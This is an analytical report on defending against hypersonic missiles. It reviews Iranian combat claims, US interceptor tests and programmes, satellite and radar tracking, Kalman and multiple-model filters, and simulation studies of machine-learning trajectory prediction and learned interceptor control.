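Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards fired the original Fattah at Israel on 1 October 2024. The Guards claimed that they used it again on 18 June 2025 and that it penetrated Israel's layered defences, according to VietTimes' *Iran lần đầu tấn công bằng phương tiện lượn siêu thanh* (2026). VietTimes dates the first reported launch of the Fattah-2 to 1 March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel. The Zambian Observer's *Iran Claims First Combat Use of Fattah-2 Hypersonic Missile* (2026) notes that there was little independent confirmation of which missile struck where.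 Videos of odd flight paths are not enough to identify the missile, because a manoeuvring warhead can produce those too.

The performance figures are also doubtful. VietTimes gives the original Fattah a range of about 1,400 kilometres and a final speed of Mach 13 to 15. A ballistic missile needs a speed of only about 3.5 kilometres per second (roughly Mach 12) when its motor burns out to travel that far, and drag then slows the warhead in the atmosphere. A missile that arrived at Mach 13 would have had the energy to fly much further, so either the stated range is too low or, more likely, the stated speed is too high.

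The Kheibar Shekan, which Iran has fired more openly, is a ballistic missile that can change course late in its flight. It has a range of about 1,450 kilometres, and some have penetrated layered defences, according to *Іран розгорнув балістичні ракети нового покоління, здатні обходити американські системи ППО* (Помазан, 2026). In August 2026 the New York Times reported that Iran had also adapted its attacks on American bases, according to Al Bawaba's *Iran developed advanced missiles in attacks on US bases* (2026). None of these accounts gives an interception rate for any particular type of Iranian missile. A missile that got through may have outmanoeuvred an interceptor, or the defenders may not have fired at it.

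### American tests

In a test, by contrast, the defender knows what the target was and whether anyone fired at it. The US Missile Defense Agency has run at least three relevant tests since 2024, each covering a different part of the problem.

On 28 March 2024, the US Missile Defense Agency and the US Navy intercepted a medium-range ballistic missile in the last phase of its flight. A ship destroyed it with an SM-6, a naval interceptor that works inside the atmosphere (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, *MDA, Navy Conducts Successful Intercept with SM-6; Advances collaboration with Australia*, 2024). The target was fast enough to count as hypersonic, but it was not a glide vehicle.

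A flight reported in June 2024 tested only tracking. The Missile Defense Agency's satellites followed the first launch of its Hypersonic Testbed, a vehicle that carries experiments and components at hypersonic speed (Albon, 2024, *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch*).

The third test, FTX-40, took place off Hawaii on 24 March 2025. A C-17 transport aircraft launched a real hypersonic target, built by Sandia National Laboratories, towards the destroyer USS Pinckney. According to Sandia Lab News, the ship received data from space and also used its own systems. The Missile Defense Agency's *MDA and Navy accomplish next step in Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025) reports that the ship detected and tracked the manoeuvring target and performed a "simulated engagement" using an upgrade to Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers.

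The test used a real target and real tracking data, but the ship did not fire a real interceptor. The test could therefore show whether the ship received the data in time and calculated a feasible launch, but not whether an SM-6 would keep up with the target's turns, find it with its seeker and hit it. The War Zone's *SM-6 Missile Closer To Proving Hypersonic Weapon Intercept Capability* reported that a live attempt, FTM-43, was planned for later. Unlike a wartime crew, the test crew also knew that a target was coming and could prepare.

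### Why the glide phase is hard to reach

The SM-6 defends only a limited area around the ship or target. To reach the glider earlier, an interceptor has to work at heights that few existing interceptors are suited to.

Steve Fetter, a professor of public policy at the University of Maryland who has long studied missile defence, argues that a glider at 40 to 50 kilometres is too low for interceptors built to work in space. He also argues that an interceptor flying at that height gets hot enough to blind its own sensor.

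Both problems follow from basic physics. An interceptor built for space carries an infrared sensor that looks for a warm object against a cold background, with no air in front of it. Inside the atmosphere, air piles up against the front of the interceptor and heats up. If the interceptor brings the air to rest, the rise in temperature is roughly

Δ*T* = *v*²/2*c*

where *v* is the interceptor's speed and *c* is the heat capacity of air, about 1,000 joules per kilogram per degree. At 2 kilometres per second that is 2,000 degrees. The hot air and the warming sensor window both glow in the infrared, and the sensor has to pick out a distant glider through that glow.

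An interceptor built for lower altitudes has difficulty steering at high altitude. The air at 45 kilometres is about a hundred times thinner than at 15 kilometres, so at the same speed the interceptor's fins produce about a hundredth of the force. To turn, it needs small rocket thrusters, which carry limited fuel.

Fetter's objection is strong, but it does not rule out interception. THAAD, an American interceptor that works above about 40 kilometres, already uses an infrared seeker to home in on targets in the upper atmosphere. Designers can cool the seeker's window or point it away from the hottest air, but nobody has yet publicly demonstrated this on a missile fast and agile enough to follow a glider.

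### The Glide Phase Interceptor

The Missile Defense Agency plans to use the Glide Phase Interceptor, which the United States is developing with Japan. A ship or a land-based Aegis site would launch it on a rocket booster. Near the target, it would release a hit-to-kill vehicle with its own seeker and thrusters.

The agency chose Northrop Grumman as the main contractor in September 2024, and Japan is to supply rocket motors and other propulsion parts. Congress had asked for 12 test rounds by the end of 2029 and full capability, with 24 interceptors, by the end of 2032. Later budget documents and testimony put the first deployment at around 2035 unless the programme gets more money. If a commander fired two interceptors at each glider, 24 would be enough for only 12 gliders.

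The agency is also looking for a defence that would be ready sooner. According to DefenseScoop, a successful demonstration of Project Maverick could lead to an interim weapon against hypersonic missiles, for use until the Glide Phase Interceptor arrives in the 2030s.

### Interceptors in orbit

Golden Dome would add interceptors in space. Existing US homeland defences were built mainly to counter North Korea and Iran, but the new programme is also meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles. According to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, space-based interceptors would attack hypersonic missiles both while the rocket is burning and later in the atmosphere, and ground- and sea-based interceptors would form a further layer below them. The article argues that cheaper launches and better sensors and computing have made this far more feasible than it was in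 the 1980s. However, the article advocates for the programme, and cheaper launches do not solve the problem of seekers overheating.

The US Space Force plans to demonstrate an initial space-based capability in 2028. It made 20 agreements worth up to $3.2 billion in total with 12 companies in late 2025 and early 2026, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. The director of Golden Dome estimates that the whole programme would cost $185 billion.

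The director, General Michael Guetlein, told senators in April 2026 that he would deliver an operational capability by mid-2028, even if that meant changing plans and using different technologies. *Golden Dome has 'pathways to pivot' if delays arise, general says* (Seck, 2026) also reported concerns in Congress about funding and a lack of regular updates. His promise does not specify how much of the first version would be in orbit. Even a successful demonstration in 2028 would be far from a working shield.

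The number of interceptors in orbit depends heavily on how quickly somebody authorises the shot. Satellites keep moving, so most of them are out of reach of any particular launch. If the interceptors are spread evenly over a sphere of radius *r* and each can reach a distance *d* in time, keeping an average of one within reach takes about

*N* = 4*r*²/*d*²

In the earlier example of a three-minute burn, 30 seconds for detection and 90 for a decision left the interceptor 60 seconds to fly 300 kilometres. With orbits 300 kilometres up, the defender then needs about 2,000 interceptors. If the decision takes 30 seconds, the number falls to about 500, and with permission given beforehand it falls to about 320. (The sum ignores differences in height and allows for one shot at one missile. Ten missiles launched together from the same area would require about ten times as many.)

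An interceptor with ten minutes to fly during an intercontinental glider's 15-minute glide could cover 3,000 kilometres, so about 20 in orbit would keep one within reach. But it would have to enter the atmosphere to hit the glider, and the heating energy per kilogram of air in front of it is about six times as great at 5 kilometres per second as at 2 kilometres per second. Attacking during the glide therefore requires far fewer interceptors and leaves more time for a decision, but the seeker is much harder to build.

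### Machine learning in these engagements

No public account documents the use of machine learning at any step of these interceptions or tests, including the Patriot engagements over Ukraine, the reported attacks by Iran and the American tests. Much of the software is secret, so its makers may use learned components without saying so, but the results above are not evidence that such components work.

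Missile Matters says that Western manufacturers continuously mine data from Ukraine to refine their missile defence algorithms, and that Russian developers probably do the same for their missiles. This is the closest the public record comes to evidence of machine learning in missile defence, but engineers could instead be studying the misses and adjusting hand-written rules. According to La Nación, Emil Michael has described a plan to give Golden Dome an open design so that the programme can bring in AI.

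Ukraine shares its Patriot data with the Pentagon and the American manufacturers, who use it to update the system. An official cited in Banker said those updates often lag behind the changes in Russia's missiles.

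## How are the missiles tracked, and can machine learning predict their path?

Defenders track hypersonic missiles with infrared satellites and with radars on land and at sea. Software called a filter combines the separate measurements into a track, which estimates where the missile is and how it is moving. Machine learning could improve that estimate or forecast where the missile will be a minute or more later. The evidence that it can improve the estimate is fairly good, though it comes from simulation, while the evidence for long forecasts is much weaker.

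### Infrared satellites and radar

An infrared satellite measures the direction of a missile's heat, but a single image doesn't show how far away the missile is. A second satellite at a different angle makes it possible to work out the distance, because the missile has to be where the two lines of sight cross. If each satellite is 1,500 km away and measures direction to within 0.05 milliradians, each line passes within 75 metres of the missile. Lines that cross at right angles then fix its position to roughly 75 metres. If they cross at only 10 degrees, the error along the lines grows to about 430 metres, so the spacing of the satellites matters as well as their number.

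Unlike infrared sensors, radar measures distance accurately, using the delay of the echo, but it measures direction less exactly. An error of 1 milliradian in direction shifts the estimated position by 500 metres at a range of 500 km. Radar also supplies its own signal, so a cool missile is no harder to find than a hot one.

The main weakness of ground-based radar is that it cannot see below the horizon. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska tracked a target built to resemble an intercontinental ballistic missile and passed the data to the American missile defence command network. However, a ballistic target is much easier to keep in view than a low-flying glider.

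Combining data from the two kinds of sensor is difficult because the software must first establish that two measurements from different angles belong to the same missile. Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defence, argued at a 2022 conference that machine learning is critical to this. AFCEA's *Hypersonic Defense Poses Colossally Hard Problem* took its title from her description of the task. On the same panel, Stefanie Tompkins, then director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, asked for some scepticism about "AI pixie dust" and warned that opponents can still easily fool machine-learning systems.

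### The satellites in orbit

The United States has had two prototypes of the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor (HBTSS) in orbit since February 2024, according to the security news site iHLS. Northrop Grumman's *Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor Satellites* describes how other infrared satellites cue the HBTSS satellites, which then supply the precise track for fire control.

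According to the Pentagon magazine Defense Acquisition (2025), the Missile Defense Agency wanted to verify that the sensors are sensitive enough, and that their data arrive reliably and quickly enough, to track a glider and support an interceptor. The satellites observed their first hypersonic test flight 119 days after their own launch. A second followed in January 2025, when a sounding rocket launched the agency's test glider (Defense Daily, *MDA Conducts Second Flight Test Experiment With Hypersonic Test Bed*). By spring 2025 the satellites had collected more than 350,000 images, though some show commercial flights and the Los Angeles fires.

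Collecting images of a missile is easier than tracking it well enough to hit it. After the first flight, the agency claimed only that the sensors had collected data, according to Albon. L3Harris' *Proven On Orbit* (2026) goes further, saying that the company's prototype proved "fire-control-quality tracking" against hypersonic threats. L3Harris says the agency confirmed in 2025 that this satellite "uniquely" tracked a live hypersonic target with the necessary accuracy and speed, which leaves out the other prototype, built by Northrop Grumman. The tracking claim is plausible, since the USS Pinckney received data from space during its simulated engagement in March 2025. But L3Harris gives no figure for the track's error or delay, and it is competing for more satellite orders.

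Those orders come mainly from the Space Development Agency, a part of the US Space Force that buys satellites in batches it calls tranches. Its Tracking Layer detects missiles, and its Transport Layer relays the data.

| Satellites | Number for tracking | Status |
|---|---|---|
| HBTSS prototypes | 2 | In orbit |
| Tranche 0 (demonstration) | 8 | In orbit |
| Tranche 1 | 28, plus 4 test satellites with finer sensors | None among the satellites launched by 10 October 2026 |
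| Tranche 2 | 54, some with fire-control-quality sensors | First nine structures complete in January 2026 |
| Tranche 3 | 108, including 18 modelled on HBTSS | Due to be ready for launch by the end of 2029 |

The agency has made faster progress with the relays. All 84 Tranche 1 satellites in orbit belong to the Transport Layer, according to Wall (2026), in *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military*. ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites* gives 2027 as the date for the first usable capability from Tranche 1. The Tranche 2 figures come from Oxford (2026), in *Sierra Space finishes first plane of SDA missile tracking satellite structures*. The Tranche 3 figures come from *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*, which also lists "global stereo coverage" as an aim, meaning that at least two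 satellites should have a missile in view wherever it flies.

A rough calculation shows how far away that is. A satellite at height *h* has this fraction of the Earth's surface above its horizon:

½ × (1 − *R*/(*R* + *h*))

At an assumed height of 1,000 km, a satellite can see 6.8% of the Earth's surface. Ten satellites give an average of 0.7 in view of any one place, and triangulation needs two. Tranche 1's 28 tracking satellites would raise the average to 2.6, but there would still be gaps because satellites are not evenly spread. The 54 in Tranche 2 would add another 3.7. These averages assume that a sensor works well all the way to the horizon, which it may not. Warning satellites in higher orbits can provide a second line of sight, but from much further away. The 693-second time budget in the worked example assumed a track from launch, so it mostly applies to a future defence.

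### Predicting and correcting

The standard tool for the cycle of prediction and correction behind a track is the Kalman filter. In the simplest case, for position along one line at a known velocity, the prediction is:

*x*ₚ = *x* + *v*Δ*t*

*P*ₚ = *P* + *Q*

Here *x* is the last estimate of position, *v* the velocity and Δ*t* the time since the last measurement. *P* is the variance of the estimate, the square of its typical error. *Q* allows for whatever the equations leave out, such as small turns, and increases the uncertainty with each prediction.

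A new measurement *z*, with variance *R*ₘ, then corrects the prediction:

*K* = *P*ₚ/(*P*ₚ + *R*ₘ)

*x* = *x*ₚ + *K*(*z* − *x*ₚ)

*P* = (1 − *K*)*P*ₚ

If the prediction has a typical error of 300 metres and the measurement has a typical error of 100 metres, *K* is 0.9. When the measurement puts the missile 200 metres beyond the predicted position, the filter moves its estimate 180 metres in that direction. The estimate's typical error is then 95 metres, slightly less than that of the measurement alone. Real filters do the same calculation in three dimensions for position, velocity and often acceleration. They can combine satellite and radar measurements because they weight each one according to its uncertainty.

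The filter calculates its uncertainty from *Q* and *R*ₘ, which engineers choose, not from how far its predictions have missed. If they chose a small *Q* because they expected nearly straight flight, *P* and *K* stay small even when the missile turns and the predictions go badly wrong. Gaudet, Durant and Furfaro (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase*, warn that a manoeuvre outside the filter's assumptions can make it overconfident and eventually cause it to lose the target.

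A simple example shows the size of the lag. Suppose the filter receives one measurement a second and corrects its velocity estimate by a tenth of the gap between the predicted and measured positions, so that a gap of 100 metres changes the estimate by 10 metres per second. In a 1 g turn, the missile's velocity changes by 9.81 metres per second each second. The filter can match that change only once the gap reaches 98 metres, or 981 metres if it corrects by a hundredth. Larger corrections reduce the lag but let more measurement error into the velocity estimate. With a measurement error of 100 metres, correcting by a tenth adds a random error of about 10 metres per second, even when the missile flies straight.

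### How uncertainty grows

Velocity errors matter much more when the software has to predict where the missile will be. An error of 10 metres per second makes the forecast position wrong by 600 metres after a minute. An unforeseen turn causes a far larger error, because the displacement, ½*at*², grows with the square of time.

| Length of forecast | Error from a velocity that is wrong by 10 m/s | Error from an unforeseen 1 g turn |
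|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 50 m | 120 m |
| 10 s | 100 m | 490 m |
| 30 s | 300 m | 4.4 km |
| 60 s | 600 m | 17.7 km |
| 120 s | 1.2 km | 71 km |

Better satellites and radars reduce the errors in the middle column, but they cannot foresee a turn.

In the worked example, the interceptor flies for 67 seconds before it meets the glider 100 km out. If the glider starts a 1 g turn as the interceptor launches, it ends up 22 km from its forecast position. New measurements during the flight let the interceptor start following the turn early, but it still has to cover most of those 22 km sideways.

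### Several assumptions at once

An interacting multiple model filter runs several Kalman filters side by side, each based on a different model of the target's motion, such as straight flight, a left turn or a right turn. After each measurement, it raises the probability of the filters whose predictions came closest to it. The track is the average of all the filters' estimates, weighted by those probabilities.

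The switch can be fast. Suppose the software starts by giving straight flight a 90% probability and a turn 10%, and then receives a measurement that is 20 times as likely if the missile is turning. The weights become 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the probability of a turn rises to 2 / 2.9, or 69%. A second measurement like it raises the probability to 98%.

The filters also exchange information before each new prediction, which is why the method is called "interacting". Each filter restarts from a blend of all the estimates, weighted by the chance that the target has just switched from one kind of motion to another. Gaudet and colleagues explain that in an older design without this exchange, a long steady manoeuvre could give one filter nearly all the probability, and the other filters' estimates were then too far off for them to take over when the target turned again.

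Using several filters is a good way to avoid relying on one fixed assumption, and Gaudet and colleagues say that many interceptor systems do this. But engineers can include only a few of the endless ways a missile can turn. Each extra filter takes computing time and spreads the probability across more options, which can eventually reduce accuracy. Engineers also usually set the chances of switching between filters in advance, so the assumed frequency of turns is the same in every engagement.

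Some researchers now add machine learning to tracking. *Space-based deep learning multi-model tracking of hypersonic targets* (2026) addresses gliders that fly S-shaped or C-shaped paths around areas they have to avoid. A single filter cannot track these gliders stably, so the paper proposes combining several motion models with deep learning.

### Learning how the turn will change

Gaudet and colleagues at the University of Arizona kept a conventional filter and used machine learning for one quantity inside it, the target's jerk, which is the rate at which its acceleration changes.

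Their standard filter is an unscented Kalman filter, a version that copes better with nonlinear relationships between position and measured angles. It estimates the target's position and velocity relative to the interceptor, plus the target's acceleration. It sets jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to zero, so it predicts that any turn will continue exactly as it is. In the learned version, a small neural network estimates jerk instead, 500 times a second. The filter's other equations are unchanged, which the researchers expect to make it easier to certify for flight than a network that does all the estimation. When they had the filter estimate jerk without a network, it did significantly worse, probably because measurements of angle and distance contain too little information about jerk.

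The network receives the filter's current estimate, the latest gap between prediction and measurement, and the size of the latest correction. One of its layers has a memory, so the network can respond to the pattern of a weave as well as the latest measurement. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning in simulated engagements, with a higher reward for a smaller estimation error. Its weights do not change after training.

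Each simulated engagement covers roughly the last four seconds before a hit-to-kill interception. The target and interceptor start 20 to 25 km apart and approach almost head-on, the target at 3 to 4 km/s and the interceptor at 2.3 to 2.6 km/s. The target either weaves smoothly or switches suddenly from one acceleration to another. Its nominal limit is 4 g in each direction, but by the end the thicker air lets it turn nearly as hard as the interceptor. The simulation includes noisy sensors, imperfect gyroscopes, uncertain aerodynamics and the bending of radar waves by the interceptor's nose cone.

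The comparison used two conventional filters. One was the best of three tuned versions of the standard filter. The other was an interacting multiple model filter with seven assumptions: zero jerk, and constant jerk forwards or backwards along each of three axes. All the interceptors had the same learned autopilot, so differences in their results come from the filters. A hit meant passing within 25 centimetres of the target, and the researchers ran 5,000 simulations for each case.

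| Target's behaviour | Used in training? | Standard filter | Multiple-model filter | Learned jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving | Yes | 31% | 42% | 60% |
| Jinking | Yes | 43% | 52% | 64% |
| Half weaving, half jinking | Yes | 40% | 47% | 62% |
| The same mix, wider range of speeds and distances | Partly | 50% | 52% | 65% |
| The same mix, initial estimates twice as uncertain | Partly | 41% | 47% | 61% |
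| Weaving with a changing rhythm | No | 23% | 31% | 58% |
| Regular full reversals ("vertical S") | No | 26% | 31% | 46% |
| One step change in acceleration | No | 83% | 72% | 72% |

The learned version is clearly better against the targets that dodge most. Its best result may be on the weave with a changing rhythm, where it loses little accuracy even though that manoeuvre was not in its training data. On the mixed manoeuvres, its hit rate is 15 percentage points higher than the multiple-model filter's.

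The learned version could still improve a lot. When the researchers bypassed the filter and gave the interceptor the target's true relative velocity, it hit 91% of the time. The learned version hit 62% of the time, which closes about a third of the gap between the multiple-model filter's hit rate and that 91%. Removing only the sensor noise raised the learned version's hit rate to 79%, and removing only the evasive manoeuvres raised it to 86%.

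The result reverses for the step change, the simplest turn in the table, where the interceptor hit 83% of the time with the plain filter and 72% with the learned one. Gaudet and colleagues suggest that both more complicated filters would improve if the designers included step changes in tuning and training, perhaps at the expense of the harder manoeuvres. That is reasonable, but a defender would then have to guess which manoeuvres to prepare for.

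In the step results, the learned filter's average error in estimating the target's acceleration was 34 metres per second squared, against 84 for the plain filter, yet interceptors using the learned filter hit less often. The average over the whole engagement evidently doesn't reflect something that decides the outcome, perhaps errors in the final fraction of a second. A study that reports a smaller tracking error without simulating the interception is therefore weak evidence of more hits.

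The paper converts its results into interceptors saved. To match one interceptor with the learned filter against the mixed manoeuvres, a defender would need 1.9 with the standard filter or 1.5 with the multiple-model filter. The formula is

log *m*₁/log *m*₂

where *m*₁ is the chance of a miss with the learned filter and *m*₂ the chance with the other one. With 38% and 60%, it gives 1.9. This would be a valuable saving for a country as short of interceptors as Ukraine, but the formula treats each miss as independent. Two interceptors with the same filter, fired at the same weaving missile, could easily miss for the same reason.

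The baselines may also be weaker than they could be. The researchers tuned the multiple-model filter with a coarse search, and more assumptions or better settings might narrow its gap with the network. The target manoeuvres randomly and does not respond to the interceptor, although the researchers warn in their introduction that future missiles may do so. All the tests were simulated. Even so, this is the best evidence here that learning can improve tracking, because the study measures hits and compares the network with a serious conventional method.

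The gain from a better filter comes after the last human decision. With four seconds to impact, the interceptor is already homing on its target, so the filter does not give a commander any more time. But it might let a commander fire fewer interceptors, or fire later with the same chance of success.

### Forecasting minutes ahead

A forecast that identified the target's path early would help much more with the time budget. In the worked example, a commander who knew where the glider was heading when it was 600 km away would have over two minutes left to fire, compared with 13 seconds at 300 km.

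Machine learning is a sensible way to predict a glider's path because its turns are not random. The glider has to avoid overheating, keep enough speed to reach its target and perhaps fly around defended areas. A neural network could learn these patterns from many example flights. Most published designs use recurrent networks, most commonly the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which process the track one point at a time and keep a memory of earlier points. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, compare all the earlier points with one another, which can be useful when an early turn helps predict a much later one.

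The best-known claim comes from China. In 2022, Chen's *Chinese researchers say they have developed AI to predict course of hypersonic missiles* reported that Zhang Junbiao and colleagues at the Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan could forecast a glider's final path and start a response with three minutes to spare. The paper behind the story is almost certainly "An intelligent trajectory prediction method for hypersonic glide vehicles", which Zhang's group published in the *Journal of Astronautics* in April 2022. As its title suggests, the paper concerns prediction, which is a separate step from launching an interceptor.

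According to the South China Morning Post, the method removes noise from the sensor data, focuses on the most recent and important measurements, and produces a result within 15 seconds on a laptop. That description closely matches the title of another 2022 paper by the group, which combines a wavelet transform (a way of separating a signal from noise) with an LSTM and an attention mechanism (a way of giving some inputs more weight). The tests simulated weapons flying at up to Mach 12.

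The story also mentions a target zone of 8 km, without explaining whether this is a radius or a width, or how far ahead it applies. If it means that the forecast is accurate to within 8 km three minutes ahead, the claim is very strong. A steady sideways acceleration of only 0.05 g that the network did not foresee would take the missile 8 km from its predicted path in that time, and 1 g would do so in 40 seconds. The result could still be correct for simulated missiles that turn in regular ways or have finished turning, but such accuracy cannot be guaranteed for a missile programmed to turn late.

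An 8 km zone would be useful for choosing a battery and launching an interceptor, but too large for the final approach. An interceptor that can pull 20 g for four seconds moves at most 1.6 km sideways, so radar and satellites would have to improve the estimate greatly while the interceptor is in flight. A researcher on a Chinese military radar programme also warned the newspaper that the hot, ionised gas around the missile can distort the radar and heat signals on which the forecast depends.

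Other groups have tried dividing the problem into steps. *高超声速滑翔飞行器智能轨迹识别与预报方法*, a Chinese paper on recognising and forecasting glide paths, uses one LSTM to identify the type of manoeuvre, such as a steady glide, skipping glide, weave or turn. Another network trained for that type then extends the path. The paper reports accurate long forecasts in simulation. The weak point is the first step, because a wrong label sends the track to the wrong network. Ren and colleagues (2023) proposed a "physics-informed" transformer for long forecasts, meaning that its training also takes account of physical laws. This should at least discourage forecasts of turns that no real glider could make.

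In *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures*, Baradaran (2025) combined three kinds of neural network and claimed high accuracy for missiles that manoeuvre in flight, but the test does not support this claim. The simulated missile's heading starts at zero and none of the equations changes it, so the missile rises and falls but never turns left or right. The networks were trained on 80% of the data from this path and tested on the remaining 20%, not on a new flight.

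The error is also surprisingly large. Baradaran gives a typical error of 3,330 without a unit, presumably in metres, since the simulation uses them. The networks forecast the missile's next position. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a second, and at 5.1 km/s the missile covers about 510 metres per step. If the networks used every step, a forecast that simply repeated the last known position would have been about six times as accurate. A reader could easily miss this because the paper reports the error as 1.83% and does not compare the networks with a simpler method.

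Studies that use a neural network to predict a missile's path should compare its forecasts with those of a plain filter, test both on flights that were not in the network's training data, and state how many seconds ahead they predict. Real flight data are scarce, so nearly all of these studies rely on paths that the researchers generated themselves.

### Carrying several paths forward

Even a well-trained network can forecast badly if it outputs only one path. Many networks, including Baradaran's, are trained to minimise the average squared error, and the best forecast by that measure is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a glider is equally likely to turn left or right at 1 g for the next minute. The average path is straight ahead, which will be 17.7 km off at the end of the minute whichever way the glider turns.

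Sandia National Laboratories' *Fortifying fire control algorithms for cooperative hypersonic target prediction and interception* (2026) describes a method that avoids this. The algorithm forecasts several possible flight paths and, when several interceptors launch, chooses meeting points according to their probability. It then keeps updating the interceptors' guidance in flight.

A made-up example shows the advantage. Suppose a glider has a 30% chance of being 17.7 km to the left, a 20% chance of being straight ahead, and a 50% chance of being 17.7 km to the right. The average position is 3.5 km to the right. An interceptor that can correct its course by 9 km and aims at the average can reach the glider only if the glider flies straight, a 20% chance. If the interceptor aims halfway between the straight path and the right turn, it can reach either, which raises the chance to 70% with the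 same forecast. A second interceptor aimed to the left covers the remaining 30%.

Sandia National Laboratories tested the algorithm in a detailed simulation of a defence around a single site, with varying numbers of interceptors. Sandia reports that the calculation is feasible and that it compared the algorithm with existing methods, but does not say how much the interception rate changed. The Missile Defense Agency is interested in using the work in two future projects, partly because the algorithm does not depend on a particular interceptor.

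Sandia's description does not mention machine learning, so it is not evidence that missile defence uses AI. The approach it describes does not require learning and is compatible with hand-written equations and probabilities. In *Trajectory Prediction Based on Multi-model and Multi-intent Fusion for Hypersonic Gliding Targets*, Li, Guo and Tang also weigh several models of a glider's motion and several possible intentions, using the same kind of Bayesian updating as a multiple-model filter.

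A network trained on realistic flights could still set some of the weights, and might estimate better than an engineer whether a left turn should get 30% or 10%. The fire-control software could keep the other paths in case the network was wrong. Sandia plans to refine how the algorithm weights the paths and to test it with several defended sites, where the direction of a turn may be the first clue to which site the missile is heading for.

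## Do learned guidance and control systems hit more often?

Learned guidance and control systems do hit more often in simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (Gaudet, 2026), an interceptor with a fully learned flight controller hit an evading hypersonic target 95% of the time, compared with 70% for a standard autopilot. Both figures assume that the interceptor knows the target's velocity exactly, which no real interceptor does. The best evidence from real flights comes from slow drones.

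These systems matter most in the last few seconds, when the interceptor's seeker is following the target. Palumbo (2010), in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, explains that guidance by the interceptor's seeker is the most accurate form of missile guidance because its information about the target improves as the distance shrinks. For example, an error of 0.2 milliradians in the target's direction misplaces it by 4 metres at 20 km, but by only 10 centimetres at 500 metres.

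### Proportional navigation

Two objects flying at constant velocity will collide if the direction from one to the other stays the same while the distance shrinks. Sailors use this rule to recognise that a ship is on a collision course with theirs. An interceptor uses it to cause a collision. It measures how fast its line of sight, the straight line to the target, is rotating, and turns in the direction that stops the rotation. Under proportional navigation, the sideways acceleration is:

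acceleration = *N* × closing speed × line-of-sight rate

*N* is a fixed number, usually between 3 and 5.

Suppose the target is 12 km away, the two missiles are closing at 6 km/s, and the line of sight is rotating at 5 milliradians per second. If neither missile changes course, the interceptor will miss by 120 metres in two seconds. With *N* = 2, the command is a constant acceleration of 60 metres per second squared, about 6 g, which removes the error just in time. With *N* = 4, the first command is 12 g, so the interceptor corrects most of the error early and turns less and less sharply as it approaches.

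The method needs very little information and no forecast of the target's path. Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010), in *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance*, say it had worked reliably for 50 years. Its weakness is that it responds to a turn only after the turn has started to rotate the line of sight. Against a target that holds a 4 g turn, an interceptor with *N* = 4 needs 8 g by the time it reaches the target, even if it responds instantly.

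*Modern Homing Missile Guidance Theory and Techniques* (2010) reports that by the mid-1970s engineers feared proportional navigation would fail against manoeuvrable aircraft and re-entry vehicles. They turned to optimal control theory, which calculates the best way to steer for a given model of the target's motion. A related method, augmented proportional navigation, adds a term for the target's acceleration. In *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025), a simulated aircraft with a learned evasion strategy still escaped a missile guided this way in about 76% of tests.

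### From a command to a turn

Guidance chooses the missile's acceleration, and flight control moves the fins to produce it. *Integrated Guidance and Control for Homing Missiles* (Palumbo, Reardon and Blauwkamp, 2004) describes the traditional design as three separate algorithms. A filter estimates the target's motion, a guidance law turns that estimate into a commanded acceleration, and an autopilot carries out the command.

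An interceptor's fins tilt its body, and the air pressing against the tilted body supplies most of the turning force. This takes a fraction of a second, which matters a great deal against a weaving target. If the target swings left and right once a second and the interceptor responds half a second late, the interceptor will be turning left when it should be turning right.

Most interceptors with four fins in a cross use a three-loop autopilot, which moves the fins based on the difference between commanded and measured acceleration and on how fast the body is rotating. Its gains are multipliers that set how strongly the fins respond to each measurement. Engineers choose the gains in advance for a range of speeds, altitudes and angles, and the autopilot interpolates between them in flight. But at hypersonic speed, heat can deform the body and fins, so the interceptor may respond differently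 from the engineers' model.

The radome, the nose cone that covers the seeker, also causes errors because it bends incoming radar waves slightly. The amount of bending depends on the angle at which the waves pass through it, so the target appears to move when the interceptor rotates. The guidance law then commands a turn, which rotates the interceptor again.

Gaudet's formula for the bending gives a false line-of-sight rotation of about 0.4 milliradians per second at the study's normal setting, for an interceptor rotating at 100 degrees per second with the target almost straight ahead. With *N* = 4 and a closing speed of 6 km/s, that produces a false command of about 1 g. If the radome bends the waves ten times as much, the false command is about 10 g, which is half the simulated interceptor's maximum acceleration along one axis at an altitude of 20 km.

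### Teaching a network to move the fins

Gaudet, who also led the study of jerk estimation, compared three flight controllers. The first was a standard three-loop autopilot, the second used a neural network to adjust that autopilot's gains during flight, and the third used a network to move the fins directly. All three received their commands from the same proportional navigation law (*N* = 4), so the study tests learned flight control, not learned guidance.

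Gaudet trained both networks by reinforcement learning. The fully learned controller takes as input the interceptor's speed, altitude, rotation and angle to the airflow, the current fin commands, and the gap between the commanded and measured acceleration. It outputs three numbers that set how fast the fins should move to pitch, yaw or roll the interceptor, and updates them 500 times a second.

The reward is highest when the measured acceleration matches the command. Rolling and rapid fin movements reduce it slightly. The network receives a bonus if the interceptor passes within 3 metres of the target. If the load on the airframe exceeds 75 g, the simulated flight ends, and the network receives a penalty and misses any further reward from that flight. During training, the software adds random variations to the network's actions. After every 30 flights, it adjusts the network's weights to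 make the better-rewarded actions more likely. It limits the size of each adjustment so that a few lucky flights can't undo what the network has already learned.

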